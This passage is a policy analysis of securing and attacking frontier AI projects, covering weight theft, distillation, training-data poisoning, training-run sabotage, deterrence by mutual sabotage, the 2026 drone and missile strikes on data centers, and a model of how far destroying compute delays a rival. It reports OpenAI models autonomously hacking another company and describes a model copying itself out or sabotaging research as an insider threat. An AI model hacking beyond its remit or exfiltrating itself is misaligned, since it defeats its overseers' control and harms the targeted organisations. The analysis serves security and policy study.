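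RAND researchers have also designed a data center for running finished models very securely. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says it could be built today with proven technology, but recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response because it would have limited connections and fixed software. It would not solve the security problem of a research project whose staff change the software every day.

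Outside help may be necessary in any case. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements, and the leaders considered a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI the most important. Some of the paper's authors disclose a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that sells AI security services, but that company would gain little from this recommendation.

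### Insiders

The best-documented insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In May 2022, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him, he began taking files about Google's AI chips and the software that lets its data centers train large models. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account over about a year. He also founded an AI company in China and told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, 22 months after the thefts began.

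A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended he would benefit China's government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood, and in September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, less one day (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four entities linked to a Chinese startup investor.

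The judge called the former Google engineer's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The case doesn't prove Chinese state espionage, but it should still worry defenders, because a trained spy with a government's help would presumably do better.

Ding took engineering knowledge, which is harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and a project can keep them on a few closely watched machines. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to them. One project could keep to that limit more easily than several companies, each with its own staff who need access.

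A researcher can pass on a new training method in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the secrets their work requires. Merging companies without doing this would make insiders more dangerous. If a project had 3,000 researchers and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a spy, the expected number of spies would be 1.5.

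| Arrangement | Chance that a spy has access to a given secret |
|---|---|
| One project that shares everything internally | 78% |
| Three companies of 1,000, each keeping its own secrets | 39% |
| One project in which 100 people know each secret | 5% |

Compartments help far more than keeping the companies separate does. But they make it harder for researchers to build on each other's ideas, which is one attraction of pooling them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to also restrict remote work, travel and communication.

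Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas, but like Aschenbrenner, they doubt that private vetting can be good enough. However, a government could offer its security clearances to several companies, and even a wartime government project can fail to catch spies, as the Manhattan Project did with Soviet ones.

### Remote intrusion

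Consolidation can narrow this route considerably, mainly by getting rid of copies. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, though she expects labs to stop. RAND points out that one poorly protected copy can undo otherwise excellent security. It cites models leaked from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks came from outsiders who had received the models legitimately.

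A single project could also disconnect its weights from the internet if it didn't sell access to its best model. Thiergart and colleagues think this will become more practical as labs approach automated AI research, because the models will then be worth more inside the lab than outside it. Their standard would put the machines that handle weights in isolated enclaves, each within one building, and physically limit how fast data can leave. These restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, in which case very high security would itself favor concentration.

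A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Merging American developers wouldn't help prevent distillation unless the new project also stopped selling its best model.

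None of these incidents involved a foreign government breaking into an AI company and taking its weights. That is little reassurance, though, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Suppliers

Consolidation would have mixed effects on supply chains. American AI companies already buy many of the same chips, so a flaw in those chips would affect them whether or not they merged. A single large buyer would have more influence over manufacturers, which could help because new security features take years to reach a finished chip. It could also inspect its purchases more carefully than several smaller buyers could.

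But a single buyer is likely to standardize its equipment, so one compromised part could end up everywhere. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using a variety of suppliers where possible. They also suggest encrypting data sent between buildings twice, with devices from two makers, so that a flaw in one device would not expose the data.

Training data is also a supply, and an attacker could plant harmful material in it. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but they admit that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. If several companies train on different data, bad material in one collection may spoil only one model, whereas a country with a single project has no other model to fall back on. Consolidation therefore probably makes theft through suppliers somewhat harder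 and sabotage through them more damaging.

### Physical access

Consolidation helps most clearly with physical access. Commercial AI chips have some features that protect data from hackers, but their makers generally don't design them to resist someone who can open the machine. Guards and walls have to make up for this. The SL5 draft calls for controlled entrances, shielding against stray electronic signals, and rooms that meet American standards for handling secret intelligence. Building all this once is much cheaper than building it at every company.

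However, the saving depends on the number of buildings, not the number of companies. A project that pooled most American chips would still have about a dozen campuses to guard.

### What Stuxnet did

The best-known case of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while operators saw normal readings. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, shortly before outside researchers discovered the worm.

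People still disagree about how much this mattered. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence for a serious delay was weak, since Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period. She also argued that the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix. But Iran's capacity might have grown faster without the worm.

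Ralph Langner, a German security expert who analyzed the code, thought the attackers could have destroyed many more centrifuges at once. He believed they chose slower damage so that Iran's engineers would blame themselves. The machines were unreliable enough to make this plausible. According to the journalist Kim Zetter, Iran normally replaced up to 10% of them each year.

### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

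Large training runs also fail often. Meta reported in 2024 that a run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Faulty hardware caused most of them. If a saboteur had caused one more failure each day, engineers on a new cluster might have thought nine a day was normal.

Such a saboteur would not have achieved much. Meta spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so each daily interruption took up little more than 1% of its time. To slow the run badly, a saboteur would need to cause many more failures, which would lead the engineers to investigate. Stuxnet's makers faced a similar tradeoff between staying hidden and doing a lot of damage.

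Sabotage that makes the finished model worse could do more harm. Developers can't predict exactly how capable a new model will be, and a disappointing result can also come from a mistake in the data or settings. Investigators have no undamaged version of the model for comparison. They may have copies saved earlier in the run, but those copies help only if investigators know when the trouble began.

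If one company's new model is disappointing while two competitors using similar methods and chips improve as expected, the first company has a reason to investigate possible sabotage. A country with a single project lacks this rough comparison, and may conclude from a disappointing model that it has reached a natural limit of the technology.

Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant hidden behavior in an American model, or just claim that it had. Either might make the United States afraid to use the model for military purposes. The claim would be hard to disprove as long as nobody can reliably detect poisoned training data, and it would do the most damage to a country that had only one frontier model.

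### What AI hackers change

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at hacking, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

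In July, OpenAI said that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech company*, 2026). No foreign government was involved. OpenAI expects such attacks "to become more commonplace" as capable models spread (Rowe, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, 2026).

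AI helps attackers mainly by making skilled work cheaper. This helps weaker groups most, since the leading intelligence agencies already have plenty of skilled hackers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's Sella Nevo expects AI to make less well-funded attackers increasingly dangerous, and proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Because RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, a company's level can fall even if its defenses stay the same. A criminal group with a good enough AI model might get past defenses that qualified as SL3 in 2024. AI is less helpful for bribing an employee or getting past a guard.

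Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, and AI developers have their newest models before anyone else. This advantage depends on how fast they install the fixes. RAND describes a break-in at the password company LastPass that started with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. A single project that approves only a small amount of software could install fixes faster than a large company with many products.

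Such a project would also contain an AI model that is very capable at hacking. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as an insider threat, although their first draft has no specific measures against it. Many of the defenses against spies, such as isolation and limits on outgoing data, would also help against such a model.

### The security that deterrence needs

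*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI (Barnett and Scher, 2025), says that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and sabotage it.

On RAND's scale, this range seems to begin at SL3, which should stop criminals and terrorists but not capable governments. OpenAI and Anthropic were close to that point in late 2026. The range ends below SL5, which should stop most top-priority state operations. Delaney therefore writes that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not pursue SL5. A rival that can still watch and hack a project has less reason to fire missiles at it.

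However, SL3 is too low for what Hendrycks and colleagues want, which is to keep powerful AI from "rogue actors", meaning small pariah states as well as terrorists. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so SL3 probably wouldn't keep it out. A project would need something like SL4, which might stop North Korea but not a top-priority Chinese operation. The range of security that would stop one but not the other is narrow, and nobody can measure security precisely enough to be sure that a project is within it.

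Better AI hackers will narrow this range. As criminals and small states become more capable, defenders will have to add protection to keep them out, and some of that protection will also keep out large states. The range will persist only if large states improve at least as fast as the defenses.

Governments would also have to choose to stay within it. A rival with enough access to watch a project could probably steal the weights too, and few governments would accept that for the sake of stability. The leaders Gekker and colleagues interviewed instead want a country that deters both theft and sabotage. If the SL5 Task Force succeeds, a lab could move from tolerable to nearly impenetrable security in six months. Like a planned dispersal, that could tempt a rival to attack first.

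A project could ease the conflict by protecting some things more than others. It could guard its weights at SL5 and let inspectors check how it uses its chips, while leaving its power supply and buildings exposed. Terrorists would then find it very hard to steal the model, and a rival government could still stop the work. But the rival would lose most of its covert options, such as tampering with a training run, and would have to rely more on attacks that everyone could see.

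## What the attacks on data centers in 2026 did

In 2026, four countries attacked data centers with drones or missiles in two separate wars. Most of the buildings hosted banking apps, email and other cloud services. None was a frontier training campus, and no government openly attacked one in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project. The attacks are still better evidence than war games of how much damage data centers can withstand, how quickly their owners recover, and what attackers gain.

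### The Gulf, March to October

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Before dawn the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense research institute RUSI, attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iran's Fars news agency said that the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate, but Iran had an obvious reason to present accidental damage as intended. Murphy's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* treats the question as open.

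AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive.

On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a state bank with close ties to the Iranian military. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data center, presumably this one, in response to Iran's strikes.

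Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to strike. About a month after the first attacks, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to *Data Center Warfare*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI was supposed to be the first tenant.

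A ceasefire broke down in July, and on July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed AWS's Bahrain site with several cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) could not verify the claim when they reported it in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, but CNN later reported that satellite images showed extensive damage.

CNN dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to April 30, which is almost certainly wrong, because Kahn described the damage in an article published on March 9 and AWS says the disruption began in March. The July attack was the second on the site, as CNN says, but it came nearly five months after the first, not three.

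On September 15, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in the worst-hit part of its Emirati operation. It was still replacing equipment and gave no date for reopening. Six months offline probably overstates how long repairs take, since few companies would hurry to install new servers in a building that might be attacked again. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

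### Russia and Ukraine

The March strikes were not the first attacks on data centers, though several writers call them the first of their kind. Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had hit a Ukrainian government data center early in the war. Militarnyi's *Unmanned Systems Forces Strike Invaders’ Data Center and Airbase* reports that Ukrainian drones hit a data center in Russian-occupied Prymorsk, and its photograph of the damage dates from February 2026. RUSI's narrower claim, that nobody had previously used physical force against a public cloud service, is easier to defend.

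In late September 2026, Russia began a campaign against Ukrainian data centers that its defense ministry called a "forced digital detox". By October 8 it had damaged or destroyed the sites of at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

Ukraine's response concentrated on Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which provides search, email, maps, taxis and cloud computing. Ukrainian drones hit three of its five data centers in four days.

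The first strike, overnight on October 8, started a fire at Yandex's Sasovo site, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down completely. Traffic on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal (Antoniuk, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*, 2026). The next day, Yandex said that drones had disabled several modules of its Kaluga site, southwest of Moscow, and that it could not yet say when the equipment would work again (Meduza, *Several modules of Yandex's data center in Russia completely knocked out*, 2026). The third site, near Vladimir, shut down completely after a strike on October 11 (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline*, 2026).

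On October 14 drones hit a data center at Balakovo that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main competitor in AI. Sberbank said that all its services were running normally. The site was still under construction, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, so few services were using it and customers would hardly notice any damage. Some Russian commentators nevertheless took the uninterrupted service as proof that Sberbank protects its buildings better, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report.

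### Which services could move

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centers with their own power and network connections. The zones in a region are usually within 100 kilometers of each other. Whether a customer recovered often depended on where it had kept copies of its data.

| Where the data was | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AWS, with a copy in another region | Most customers were running again elsewhere |
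| AWS, only in the worst-hit Emirati zone | AWS can't restore it |
| AWS, anywhere in Bahrain but nowhere else | AWS can't restore it |
| Yandex cloud files, which Yandex copies across four zones | Some may be recoverable |
| Customers' own virtual machines at Yandex | Depends on whether the customer bought or made a backup |

The Bahrain customers are the most instructive case because some had presumably paid for copies in several zones. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what these services were designed to withstand. They were designed for accidents. If each zone had a 1% chance of a disastrous fire each year, and fires were independent, two particular zones would both burn in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. That calculation doesn't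 apply in a war, because an enemy who can reach one zone can usually reach its neighbor too. Copies have to be far enough apart that one enemy is unlikely to hit them all, preferably in different countries.

Moving a service also requires spare machines. After the first strike, Yandex shifted work to its other sites but warned customers that they might not be able to start anything new. A hypothetical company with five equal sites, each normally running at 70% of capacity, could lose one site and still carry all its work on the other four. If it lost three, the remaining two could carry only 57% of the work.

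An AI developer would probably have less spare capacity than that. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the head of one of AWS's business partners, who says people don't realize how scarce compute is. A company that lost its training site and had no idle campus in reserve could be like an AWS customer with perfect backups and no server to load them onto.

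### Yandex's supercomputers

Of these attacks, the strikes on Yandex came closest to hitting an AI project. The three sites housed all three of the company's supercomputers, which train its AI models, and Reuters described the October attacks as apparently aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. Kyiv says it was retaliating for the strikes on its own data centers. Both could be true, but Yandex runs so much of daily life in Russia that it would have been an attractive target even without any AI.

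By mid-October, neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the attacks damaged any supercomputers. The machines use Nvidia's A100 chip, which dates from 2020, and sanctions would make replacements slow and expensive to obtain. A small loss of old chips could hurt Russia more than a larger loss would hurt a country that can order new ones.

The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia is already so far behind. Sberbank says Russia is up to nine months behind, while the Council cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years. Sberbank's estimate is probably too optimistic, since it sells one of the Russian models being compared.

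The Kaluga site is also much smaller than an American campus. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* puts it at 63 megawatts, about 6% of the capacity of Amazon's campus in Indiana. The strikes disabled only parts of the Kaluga site. The same few drones might leave most of a gigawatt campus running, although they would do more damage if they hit something the whole campus depended on.

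### What the attackers wanted

Iran gave more than one reason for attacking AWS. In March, Fars said the aim was to identify the role such data centers play in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities". In July, the Guards said they attacked in response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state media report *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (Sputnik, 2026). CNN reports that they also said they chose Amazon because it provides cloud services to American military intelligence.

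The military benefit to Iran is hard to see. AWS runs some work for the American military, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings it hit handled any of this work. Kahn found no public evidence on whether the attacks affected military computing. The American campaign continued, and in July the United States bombed Iran on at least ten consecutive nights.

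RUSI suggests two other motives, and Iran had more success with both. One was to make ordinary people feel the war, and the failure of payments and banking apps probably did that. The other was to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. In September, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reported that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi complex, where it had planned to take 20% of the 5-gigawatt capacity. The Emirates were also revising their plans for the complex to protect it better. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the strikes on data centers, because Iran was also attacking refineries and had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which would have worried investors anyway.

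Insurers have reacted too. CNN reports that cover for data centers has become much more expensive and is sometimes unavailable. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said that some clients were hesitating to go ahead with projects and some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners need separate cover for it. CNN expects that technology companies will have to bear part of the risk themselves. Lenders normally require insurance, so a lack of affordable cover could delay a campus that depends on loans. A state-funded megaproject would be less affected than a private one because a government can pay for its own losses.

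Ukraine's stated aim was retaliation. President Zelensky did not claim the first strikes, but he said that Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion" (Kanchwala (2026), in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). The strikes succeeded as retaliation. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating, and Yandex's shares fell by more than 3% after the first strike and about 4% after the second. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places the strikes in a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses need. It is unclear whether they will deter Russia from hitting more Ukrainian data centers, and neither country has shown much restraint in attacking refineries or power stations. Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon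 disputed this.

The attacker probably has the cost advantage. Most estimates put the price of a Shahed drone in the tens of thousands of dollars, and one AI server can cost more than that. But the attacker also pays for every drone that misses or that air defenses shoot down, and the cruise missiles used in July cost far more. Defending against the attacks uses up expensive interceptors, and RUSI counts this among Iran's aims. These figures are not enough to calculate a reliable ratio of cost to damage.

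Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy at the University of St Andrews, sees data centers as an effective new class of target, and Emily Harding of CSIS calls the attacks "a sea change in warfare". Other analysts see less change, or think Iran's attempt to pressure the United States failed. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. The attackers caused a lot of civilian disruption with few weapons, and some of the damage to the Gulf's AI plans may last. But there is little sign that hitting data centers changed the course of either war. A maiming attack on an AI project would only need to stop the machines. By that narrower test, the 2026 attacks support O'Brien's view, since several sites stopped completely and some were still mostly offline six months later.

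The attacks are also relevant to two objections to mutual sabotage as a deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that the world would regard bombing a data center as an outrage. A year later four governments had done it, and the attacks caused much less shock than that argument implied. The other objection is that nobody would dare to strike a nuclear-armed country's AI sites. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, struck the sites of all Yandex's supercomputers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

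However, this supports deterrence less than it appears to. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, and each had already bombed the other's refineries, power stations and ports, so attacking a data center was a small escalation. Firing a missile at an American or Chinese campus in peacetime would be a much larger one. Harding wants the United States to adopt a policy of deterring attacks on its data as well as on its people. If it did, a rival would have to take the possibility of retaliation for sabotage more seriously.

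### Whether a commercial data center is a lawful target

An article on the legal site Just Security covers when data centers count as military objectives and what precautions an attacker must take if civilians also use them. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified that treaty, but most states accept these rules as binding on everyone.

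A data center that an army runs for itself is clearly a military target, and one that serves only shops and banks is clearly not, but commercial clouds often serve both kinds of customer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the American military, so Iran's argument is more than a pretext. But a contract with Amazon doesn't show that a particular building in Bahrain was used for military work. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that data centers aren't labeled as holding military data. Cloud companies also don't publish where they run each customer's work, and they can move it between buildings.

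The law requires an attacker to do what it feasibly can to check that a target is military before it strikes. Iran's explanation in March makes it harder for Iran to claim that it met this requirement, because if the purpose of the strike was to find out what role the data centers played, Iran did not know their role when it attacked them.

It is unlawful to attack even a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. RUSI doubts that the AWS strikes would pass this test even if the buildings had been running American or Israeli military work, because so many civilian services depended on them. Lawyers disagree about how much of that harm counts. A hospital losing power clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a lost database or a day without card payments does.

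Attacking a government's AI megaproject in wartime would be easier to justify than attacking an ordinary cloud site. If the project were developing weapons or running military intelligence, its contribution to military action would be obvious, and an attack on a remote campus that served no banks or hospitals would harm fewer civilians. Centralizing AI work under the government could therefore remove some of the legal protection that work has when it shares data centers with civilian computing.

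These rules govern only how countries fight. A state that attacked a rival's AI project in peacetime would also have to justify using force at all under the United Nations Charter, which allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. The governments that struck data centers in 2026 were already at war, so their attacks did not test whether a state could justify bombing an unfinished AI project as self-defense.

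## How long destroying compute would delay a rival

The attacks of 2026 kept some data centers mostly offline for six months, but losing a data center for that long need not set a country's AI research back by six months. The country can move work to surviving sites and keep installing new chips. Any policy of stopping a rival by force therefore depends on a successful attack keeping the rival from building smarter-than-human AI, an assumption that MIRI spells out in its analysis of deterrence.

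A quantitative model from 2026 tests this assumption for the United States and China. Its author estimates that even extensive attacks on compute would delay either country by only about one to five years. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

### How the strike model works

The author first sets targets in effective compute, the number of operations in a training run adjusted for the quality of the training methods. If researchers find a way to reach the same ability with half the operations, their effective compute doubles without any new chips. The adjustment matters because the author doubts that hardware alone can make training runs more than about a thousand times larger by 2030, so any further growth would have to come from better methods. The targets correspond to milestones from the forecasting group AI Futures,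 such as an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and, later, superintelligence.

The second step is to forecast how many chips each country will have. For China, the author uses two estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip China has obtained by any route, and a companion article by Nick Corvino infers the total from what Chinese AI models need. Together they suggest that China has about 14% of the world's compute. The author lowers this to 9% by the time of an attack, assuming the United States will have cut off some of China's access to chips through imports, smuggling and renting.

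The third step uses a model of software progress, also from AI Futures. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and they increasingly use AI systems to design and run the tests, so a country that loses chips also improves its methods more slowly.

Finally, the author removes some of the country's compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the target. The attacks vary in how much compute they destroy, whether they also hit chip production, and whether they continue. The author also tests what happens if the country gives its surviving chips to one developer.

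### Existing chips and future chips

The smallest attacks in the model hit either the largest data centers or chip production. Destroying 50–90% of a country's existing compute changes the timeline very little, because each year's new chips add more compute than the previous year's.

For example, if a country has 100 units of compute and expects to add 150 within a year, an attack that destroys 90 units would leave it with 160 at the end of the year instead of 250. That is a serious loss, but without the attack the country would have reached 160 only about six months earlier. The table continues the example, assuming that compute would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than in 2025. The figures in brackets show how many months behind schedule the country is.

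| Time since the attack | No attack | 90 units destroyed | Production cut by 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 (30) | 100 (0) | 10 (30) |
| 1 year | 250 | 160 (6) | 115 (10) | 25 (30) |
| 2 years | 625 | 535 (2) | 153 (18) | 63 (30) |
| 3 years | 1,563 | 1,473 (less than 1) | 246 (24) | 156 (30) |

The delay to research will differ somewhat from these delays in replacing chips. The country also loses a year or more of work that the destroyed chips would have done, so its research recovers more slowly than its hardware. But a tenth of the compute supports much more than a tenth of the progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. By that rule, losing 90% of its compute would set a country back one to two years if the loss were permanent,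 and less if it soon replaced the chips.

Attacking chip production, by contrast, has no effect on the first day and a larger effect each year. In the strike model, the longest delay from attacking chip production is nearly ten times the longest from hitting data centers alone. Only a few factories in the world make frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, does nearly all the leading-edge fabrication and packaging. The strike model's author thinks that losing the world's frontier factories would probably remove more than 90% of new compute for years, even if the suppliers of their machines and memory were untouched.

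Cutting off chip production works best before most of the chips a rival will need have been made. But by the time AI systems are powerful enough to frighten a government into attacking, the rival will already have installed most of those chips. Cutting off production would then achieve little, and a government that wanted a quick delay would have to attack data centers instead. Few leaders would risk attacking earlier, over systems that nobody has built.

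The medium attacks combine the two. They add little to the longest possible delay, but they remain useful later. A country that has just lost most of its installed chips has a greater need for new ones, so interrupting the supply still hurts it.

In the maximal attack, the attacker destroys 90% of the rival's compute and then 90% of whatever the rival adds each month, indefinitely. This works much better than a single strike, partly because compute has diminishing returns. A research program that goes from 100 units of compute to 50 loses its least useful experiments, but one that goes from 2 units to 1 may lose something essential. However, the attack would be an open-ended bombing campaign against a nuclear power, and it would be very hard to end through negotiation.

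Even that would only delay the rival. Researchers would still have the methods they had already discovered, and they could keep looking for better ones on their remaining chips. If AI systems are doing much of the research by then, the author expects efficiency to improve too fast for any of these attacks to stop the rival from reaching superintelligence.

### How an attack could create a megaproject

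A country under attack can also make better use of its remaining compute. In the strike model, the government gives the leading developer 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of any built afterwards, and the developer uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack.

The explanation for this result is that a country's leading developer normally uses only a small share of the country's compute for research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research, out of an American stock of around 14 million. If an attack had destroyed 90% of that stock and the government had given OpenAI 90% of the rest, OpenAI would have had about 1.26 million H100-equivalents for research, roughly 50% more than before the attack.

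When an attack hits only chip production, pooling can leave the leading developer better off than it would have been without the attack, at least for a while. The author's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that is meant to slow American AI but alarms Washington into pooling the country's chips. Rivals fear a national megaproject partly because it would concentrate compute in this way, so an attack could cause the concentration it was meant to prevent.

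CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* offers some independent support for expecting governments to react like this. It predicts that, even without an attack, China will respond to its existing chip shortage by gathering chips into clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly match the American ones. Extra compute helps a project that is behind. In Gan's model, a country six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader.

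The 90% transfer is still optimistic. The surviving chips would be of different makes, in buildings owned by competing companies, so OpenAI's engineers could not use all of them the day after an attack. Chips scattered over many small sites may also be a poor substitute for a large campus for training one very large model. They are probably better suited to small experiments and to running AI systems that do research, since neither needs all the chips to work together. The transfer would also take compute away from most of the businesses that use AI. A government might accept that in a war but would find it hard to defend after a small attack.

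### Whether the rebuilding would happen

The delays are short only if the victim keeps building at the planned pace, whatever the cost. The author acknowledges that attacks would probably scare off private investors and insurers, and that the government might have to replace them.

The war in the Gulf is only a partial test of how long destroying compute would delay a rival. In April, Epoch AI expected that perceived danger might lead companies to cancel data centers there, but that the worldwide buildout would mostly continue. Big technology companies pay for most of it from their own profits, and total spending on AI infrastructure may soon pass $1 trillion a year, compared with tens of billions from Gulf investors. Epoch AI also doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, and thought that the United States might eventually absorb projects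 that other regions lost. If the United States itself were attacked, the industry would have no comparably large place to move its projects.

Insurers were already nervous about American projects before anyone had attacked one. *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) describes their skepticism as the latest obstacle for developers, after hardware shortages, angry neighbors and slow permits. *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026) cites research by the insurance broker Howden, which found that exposure to war, natural disasters and liability claims is clustering in ways that individual insurance programs don't capture. One attack could therefore cause losses under many policies, and insurers might respond by withdrawing from the whole industry instead of one site.

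A second problem is that the strike model covers only the loss of compute and leaves out damage to the electricity supply that replacement chips would need. A financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, suggests that this omission could be important. In the model, how quickly a data center gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do, and a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Even in peacetime, developers wait in long queues for grid connections.

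Suppose that half of the illustrative country's 150 new units can't go into service in the first year, because investors withdraw or power isn't available. The country would then have 85 units after a year instead of 160, and would be about 14 months behind schedule instead of six. The delay would still shrink once construction recovered, but a rival that cared mainly about the next year would have gained a lot more.

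The model also leaves out harm to staff. A country can buy more chips, but it can't quickly replace experienced researchers, and some survivors might quit rather than work at a site a foreign military has just attacked. This is another reason the estimated delays may be too short.

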